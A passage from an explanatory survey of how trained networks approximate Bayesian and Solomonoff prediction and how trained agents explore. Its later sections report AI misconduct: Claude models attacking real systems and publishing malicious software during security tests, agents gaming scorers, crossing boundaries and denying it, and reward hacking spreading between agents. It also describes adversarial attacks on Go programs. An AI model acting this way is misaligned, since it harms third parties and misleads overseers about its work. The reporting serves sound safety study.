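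The derivation assumes that the network has enough capacity and memory to represent the mixture, that the optimiser finds the right weights, and that later tasks come from the training distribution. The optimiser can fail even when a good solution exists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) tested a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find it.

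### Tests against the exact answer

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studies 14 tasks for which the researchers could compute the optimal behaviour. In ten tasks, the network predicted draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits with a discount factor of 0.95. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTMs, which are networks that carry a memory state from one step to the next.

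Over 500 test episodes per task, they found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents in their predictions on the first ten tasks and in their reward on the bandit tasks. Networks that saw only a short window of recent observations did much worse, as the memory condition implies.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal computations. For a coin, a Bayesian needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the LSTM's memory states into such counts, and the counts led to almost exactly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. It may have different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which a Bayesian treats as the same evidence. Similar internal states are weak evidence by themselves, and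 weaker than the match in behaviour, because untrained networks also showed low state differences on the bandits.

These tasks have few unknowns. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used three sources of data to move closer to Solomonoff's setting. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and tested them on 6,000 more sequences.

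The first source produces binary sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayes-optimal predictions for these sequences. The largest transformer matched the algorithm, and the largest LSTM matched or came close to it. The second source combines 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, on which the largest transformer did best.

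The third source was a universal machine running random programs, each for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Nobody can compute the optimal predictions for this source, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the optimal loss. If a 40-bit program prints a sequence, the mixture's loss on that sequence is at most about 40 bits. All the networks beat this bound on average, although they did not see the programs. But many other programs may print the same sequence, and the mixture adds up their weights, so its true loss could be far below the bound. The result shows that the networks learned a great deal about the machine's output, but not how close they came to the optimum.

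Researchers can compute exact answers only for a restricted class of tasks, but recent work has extended the comparison to harder statistical problems. In empirical Bayes problems, a statistician estimates many unknown quantities at once, such as each driver's accident rate from one year's count, without knowing how the rates are distributed. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why a transformer trained only on synthetic data had done well on such problems in a 2025 study. For Poisson-distributed counts, they proved that some training priors let a pretrained Bayesian estimator adapt to arbitrary test distributions. Their proof is about the ideal estimator, regardless of which network approximates it.

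### The training distribution as the prior

The weights w(ν) in the derivation are the frequencies of tasks in the training data. They play the same role as 2^(−K(ν)) in Solomonoff's predictor, so whoever assembles the data chooses the prior. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) recommends using this to set the prior, by training networks on artificial datasets whose generator defines the one wanted.

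Even when training data come from a universal machine, a designer can choose among many distributions over programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the resulting mixture remains universal under almost any computable distribution that gives every program a nonzero probability. They used this freedom to obtain interesting programs 137 times as often. A designer could also use it to favour a dogmatic prior.

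With an exact mixture, a task's rarity adds little to the bound on total error, which grows only with log(1/w(μ)). *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) showed that rarity can have a larger effect when the divergence D is a small number η instead of zero. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the network's total squared error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most η · ln 2. In a single task μ, however, the excess can be proportional to η/w(μ), and the paper proved that no better general bound is possible.

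Suppose that one training sequence in 2²⁰ (about a million) comes from a deterministic task with an opening that no other task produces. After this opening, the mixture assigns probability 1 to each correct symbol, but suppose the network assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two possible symbols for 1,048 steps. This adds 1,048 bits of loss on the rare sequence but only 0.001 bits per sequence to the average training loss, so an average over many tasks would hardly show the failure. On the rare task, the network's total squared error rises by 524, while the exact mixture's total is at most about 14.

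The remedy is to train more on the tasks that matter. With η still at 0.001, raising this task's share of the training data to 1% reduces Li and Teng's bound on the total squared error for the task from about 940 to about 6. They use the same theorem to justify mixing old data into fine-tuning, where giving the new tasks a larger share weakens the guarantee for the old ones.

Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine matter more for prediction. Switching to a machine that needs a c-bit interpreter still adds a multiple of c to the error bound, but now it also multiplies η by as much as 4^c, or about a million when c = 10.

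An agent faces a further problem because its actions determine which predictions matter. Suwandi proved that the rarity of a task and the rarity of an action can multiply. If only one training sequence in 100 contains the action that leads to the bad predictions above, the same 0.001 bits allow about 105,000 bad predictions instead of 1,048. The rarities do not multiply if the history before the prediction reveals nothing about the task.

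A network can reach the minimum loss and still mislead a planner. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives a reward with probability 0.5 and another action does so with probability 0.9. All the training data come from the safe action, so the network's loss is the same whatever it predicts for the other action. If it predicts 0.1, the planner always chooses the safe action and never discovers the error, much like an AIXI agent that has stopped exploring.

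### Outside the training distribution

The approximation can break down on sequences longer than those used in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Transformers, often the best networks at the original length, failed to generalise, while LSTMs performed best on the binary source. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the transformers failed because they labelled each symbol with its absolute position, and training included no labels above 256. Encoding relative positions might have helped. If so, the failure comes from one design choice rather than a general limit on transformers. The log-loss derivation could not have predicted the failure, because it covers only sequences of the trained length.

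New kinds of data are harder still. The networks trained on the universal machine did somewhat better than chance on the other two sources, so they had learned some patterns that carry over, but their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks improved only slightly. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or combinations of these (*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*). The networks could learn to compress several kinds of data well, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds missing from training. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues contrast this weak transfer with large foundation models. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, a trained network has no performance guarantee on a computable source that its training data never included.

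Departing from the exact Bayesian mixture can also help. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed list of linear regression tasks. The exact Bayesian predictor for this training gives zero probability to any task not on the list. Transformers trained on a short list behaved like this predictor. Once the list was long enough, they behaved as if any linear relationship were possible, so they did better on new tasks than the exact predictor would have. Limits of the network or its training had given it a broader prior than the list of training tasks would have.

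### Imitating posterior sampling

A network trained to maximise reward tends towards the Bayes-optimal policy. Training it to predict the optimal action instead leads to Thompson sampling, which keeps exploring. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. During training, the transformer receives a record of interactions with a task, and the designers, who know the task, supply the optimal action as the target.

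By the same derivation as before, the best prediction is the posterior probability that each action is optimal. In a bandit problem, sampling an action from these probabilities is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues proved a corresponding equivalence for Markov decision processes, assuming the network fits its training distribution perfectly. In their bandit experiments, the network explored about as well as standard algorithms.

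In the lever example, the Bayes-optimal agent permanently stopped pulling the left lever once failures had cut the probability of A to 1/17, but a network that imitates posterior sampling still pulls it one time in 17 at that point. If A is true, the payouts from these pulls eventually raise the probability of A again. If B is true, each such pull loses 0.3 in expected reward, but the pulls become rarer.

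The training records must come from a player with no private knowledge of the task. Suppose an expert who knows the answer pulls the left lever in A and the right lever in B, and the network learns to continue the expert's transcripts. When the network acts for itself, it starts on the left half the time. After a left pull, it treats its own action as proof of A, because left pulls occur only in A in the data, and it pulls left forever, even if the lever pays only 20% of the time. Suwandi notes that demonstrators with hidden information violate his assumptions for this reason. Joint AIXI can also confuse its own actions with evidence about the environment. The problem may extend beyond bandits, since *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes current AI agents as built on models that predict actions and percepts jointly.

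*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) extended the analysis by proving that transformers can approximate several exploration algorithms, including Thompson sampling for linear bandits. The error bound grows with the mismatch between the policy that collected the data and the one the network should imitate.

### Is in-context learning in language models Bayesian?

Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. *An explanation of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference* (Xie et al., 2022) proposes that a model infers the task from the examples in the same way that it infers a document's topic and format from the words so far. A document usually keeps to one topic and format, so the model has to infer them to predict the next word well. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept this explanation and suggest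 that in-context learning could be a sign of approximate Solomonoff induction.

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the Bayesian account on language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). A Bayesian's forecasts should not drift on average when it continues a sequence with its own samples. For example, a Bayesian who considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen six heads in ten tosses gives the next toss a 7/12 chance of heads. After another head the forecast would be 8/13, and after a tail 7/13, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 7/12. The language models' forecasts drifted in some experiments, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

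This rules out a Bayesian who believes that the order of the tosses carries no information. But a language model learns from text written by people, in which a list of tosses may alternate too often or stop for effect, so a perfect Bayesian mixture over such text could also fail the test. Almost any consistent set of predictions is Bayesian under some prior, however, so the hypothesis is testable only if someone specifies the prior. Mikulik and colleagues could do this for their coins, but nobody can do it for the text of the internet. Wei (2025), in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, therefore treats an ideally trained transformer as Bayesian by construction and asks which prior a real one has internalised.

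The claim about Solomonoff induction is stronger and has less support. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction is consistent with Solomonoff induction but does not show that a model performs it. A standard compression program can exploit repetition without considering any hypotheses about what generated the data. It would find no repetition to exploit in a long string of digits of π, although a short program generates them. Evidence for Solomonoff-like induction would have to come from sequences like this, whose regularities ordinary statistics cannot detect.

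### The argument in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues argue from two results that current methods could achieve a great deal. A universal agent can move most of its computation into its predictor, as in Self-AIXI and in Kim and Lee's AIQI, and log-loss training could, in principle, bring a predictor to the universal limit. On this view, pretraining on internet-scale data is a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research behind this view.

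The argument assumes a sufficiently expressive model and a powerful enough optimiser, as discussed above. *From AGI to ASI* calls its case "neither complete nor conclusive" and lists weaknesses of today's models in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. It also leaves open how far reinforcement learning after pretraining teaches a model to make decisions as AIXI would. The derivation does not cover this stage, because training no longer minimises log loss on the pretraining data.

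AIXI's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may remedy this. The resulting prior would reflect what people record and care about, but the learner would no longer have a guarantee for every computable environment, and rare tasks would still be subject to the errors that Li and Teng describe.

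## Exploration, opponents and reward in trained agents

Trained networks can match the exact Bayesian answer on small tasks, but nobody can compute that answer for a large language model, so researchers can only observe how such models behave. Some language models stop exploring too soon, some game-playing programs lose to opponents that exploit a weakness, and some agents collect reward without doing the task. These failures resemble those in the theorems, but nobody has shown that any of these systems meets a theorem's assumptions, so the causes may differ.

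### Language models on bandit problems

In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether language models explore well without extra training. The prompt described a bandit problem and the results so far, and the model chose the next lever. The team rarely found robust exploration, according to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which reviews this line of work.

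*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) showed that how newer models explore can depend heavily on the names of the levers. The three levers gave 75, 50 and 25 points. In the simplest version these rewards never varied, so trying each lever once was enough to find the best. Regret ranged from 0 for always choosing the best lever to 1 for always choosing the worst, and random choices would score 0.5. UCB, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to levers it has rarely tried, scored 0.15.

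With meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB. Austin and colleagues then labelled the worst lever "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In a version where the levers stood for clothing recommendations, OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option essentially every time, and Qwen3 had a regret of 0.90. Gemini's regret was 0.22, but it rose to 0.56 when the misleading labels drew on knowledge about clothing.

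OLMo resembles an agent with a dogmatic prior, whose expectations keep it from taking the action that would refute them. This is only an analogy, since Austin and colleagues attribute the effect to "semantic priors" learned from text without connecting it to a theorem, and the model faces no threat of hell. OLMo is also easier to correct, because when the labels were misleading, a warning about them and an instruction to explore usually reduced regret.

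Subtracting 100 from every reward also changed the models' behaviour. The payouts became −25, −50 and −75. The best lever and the differences between payouts stayed the same, but the models explored much more. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models expect rewards on the scale common in their training text. A Bayesian agent that did not know the scale might do the same, since it would take a negative score as evidence that something better was available. The experiments had only ten runs per condition and included none of the strongest current models.

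Language models also explore poorly in larger search problems. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that explore first and exploit later beat the models on every task and at every budget. In one task, models often settled near a local maximum early and made most of their remaining attempts close to it.

Strong priors may not explain why language models explore too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and acted on that intention. But the stated intention did not predict how much new information their choices produced, and they stayed close to what they had already tried. They also overreacted to new data instead of clinging to their priors. Orseau's agent stops exploring because it calculates that another test is not worth the expected loss, whereas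 these models tried to explore but were bad at choosing informative tests.

### What training on bandits changes

Training can raise a model's average reward without making its exploration reliable. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on five-lever problems lasting 50 pulls. Some versions learned to imitate worked UCB calculations, and others learned by reinforcement, either from the levers' rewards or from a reward for agreeing with UCB. The trained agents performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long, but they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring early and never recover.

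One of the paper's sample prompts helps to explain why short games do not discourage this. After 20 pulls, the best-looking lever has an average reward of 1.015 from seven pulls, and the worst-looking has −0.249 from a single pull. UCB gives each lever the score

average reward + 0.5 · √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of times the agent has pulled that lever. The two scores are about 1.34 and 0.62. Because ln t keeps growing, UCB will eventually return to the neglected lever, but if the averages stay the same this happens only at around step 900. In a game of 50 or even 300 pulls, an agent that had dropped the lever forever would look no different.

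Chen and colleagues argue that training for average performance encourages short-term reward seeking. Their argument fits the result that perfect training for reward produces a Bayes-optimal policy for the training tasks. Such a policy can abandon the best lever. However, the result is proved only for perfect training, and they did not show that their agents came close to it. The result also does not explain why agents rewarded for agreeing with UCB learned greedier variants that earned more than UCB.

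### Solutions the base model almost never produces

Exploration also matters during training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, a language model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how much this limits the result. They compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better at small k but worse at large k.

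For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would have a more than 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that the base model limited what training could achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning patterns. AIXI can similarly learn from another policy's exploration when its own is insufficient, but this analogy is not part of their argument.

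High values of k can overstate a base model's ability, because more attempts give it more chances to be right by luck. A model guessing at random among 100 possible answers has a more than 99% chance of being right at least once in 500 attempts. The experiments also date from early 2025 and used the training methods of that time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training with a curriculum, which selects and orders tasks to help the model build up to harder ones.

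The password environment shows why a curriculum could make such a difference. Suppose that training on a 20-bit password rewards the first bit, then the first two bits, and so on, and that the agent keeps what it has learned. Each new bit takes at most two attempts, so after at most 40 attempts the agent can reliably type a password that it initially had a one-in-a-million chance of typing. If only the complete password earned a reward, finding it would take about 524,000 attempts on average.

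An agent therefore provably needs at least one success to learn an isolated task that gives no partial reward. The claim that the base model sets a general limit is empirical, not provable. It concerns particular training runs, and partial rewards or skills learned on other tasks can overcome the limit.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide some of the strongest evidence that trained models can explore well. In *TasteVal*, they tested how efficiently 20 models chose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one high-end GPU.

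Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that needed half the computing time to reach the same score would have an efficiency of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

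Newer models were also more persistent. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models often found one working solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings. Giving a model more computation for reasoning between experiments also tended to improve its efficiency.

One remaining weakness was that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs. The best experts did this first, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. No official submission, by a model or a human expert, contained a structural component that wasn't already in the literature.

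The problems also gave fast, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of them, the efficiency of another model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant. The experts had been given the scoring function, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them.

Agents did less well at choosing experiments in a biology laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided,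 so an equally good alternative might lose marks.

Inventing a new method is a harder test than choosing an experiment within a given problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

None of these results contradicts the theorems on exploration. TasteVal compares a model with experts on eight problems, not with the best possible policy in every environment of a class. An agent that isn't asymptotically optimal can still explore better than people do on the problems people care about.

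### Opponents that exploit a blind spot

A program with a superhuman record against ordinary opponents can still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

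Lattimore and Hutter's theorem provides a similar opponent for every computable policy, an environment that runs a copy of the policy and rewards whatever the policy avoids. This is only an analogy, because their environment can assign rewards freely, while a Go adversary has to win under the rules. Go is a finite game of perfect information, so under rules that exclude draws, one side can force a win, and no adversary could beat a program that played that side perfectly. KataGo's losses reveal a gap in what it learned and don't imply that every possible Go program can be beaten.

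KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had little experience of opponents this strange. This resembles a missing grain of truth, but it is again an analogy because KataGo does not maintain a Bayesian prior over opponents.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted after KataGo trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examined three defences. The first had KataGo practise from positions that arise in the attack. The second alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. The retrained programs withstood the original attack, but newly trained adversaries could still beat them. The vision transformer was also vulnerable.

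Go should be a favourable case for defence, because the programs already play far better than people and making them harder to exploit need not weaken them in ordinary games. The second defence was a small version of the arms race that Lattimore and Hutter had warned about. Repairing each known weakness helped against the attacks that had revealed it, but did not guarantee protection against the next attacker.

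### Disregarding evidence about the environment

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

Anthropic's first report, in July 2026, covered three of the cases and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, the company concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It instead identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

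In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record, changing the evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

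Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual outputs from the incident without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. This comparison is not conclusive, because the missing history included a claim that the environment was simulated, which a Bayesian agent would give some weight. If that claim made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as reality, and each independent sign was 10 times as likely in a real system as in a simulation, the agent would need four signs before it considered reality more likely.

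In the theorems, the agent keeps a mistaken belief because it never takes the action that would produce evidence against it. Mythos 5 had the evidence and discounted it, so a dogmatic prior is at best a loose analogy, and Anthropic does not make the comparison.

Anthropic also observed something that suggests a different explanation. When Mythos 5 saw signs that its environment was real, it sometimes remarked that its planned next step would work both in a simulation and on the real internet. If an agent cares only about completing its task, and the same action is best in both cases, learning which case is true will not change what it does. An agent that also cared about harm to outsiders would have reason to stop even if it thought it was probably in a simulation, because the harm would be real if it was wrong.

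An internal research model tested whether its environment was real and drew the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic found no single cause in its training data. Biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning, and more alignment training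 reduced it.

### Cheating for reward

Trained agents seldom control their inputs completely, as a delusion box would let them, but they can often fool whatever scores their work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

The test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers three forms of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates for 8 of the 20 models are as follows.

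| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Ring and Orseau's delusion box argument concerns an agent that chooses every action to maximise its future reward signal. Past rewards shaped a trained model, but it need not pursue reward while it works, so the argument applies to these results only by analogy. Some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates, whereas one would expect better planners to cheat more if the argument applied directly. The rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so how developers train a model evidently matters a great deal.

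The tasks matter too. Jaffe and Sherburn's automated auditor found no cheating in the official TasteVal submissions of the leading current models, which they attribute partly to careful design of the prompts and tasks. But in July 2026, all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the concern that such behaviour will carry over to settings where more is at stake, but Gray Swan's rates do not measure how far it does.

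An agent's rate of cheating can also change when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents and six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

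The effect carried over to new problems, where agents had no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a group, where other agents can see an accepted cheat.
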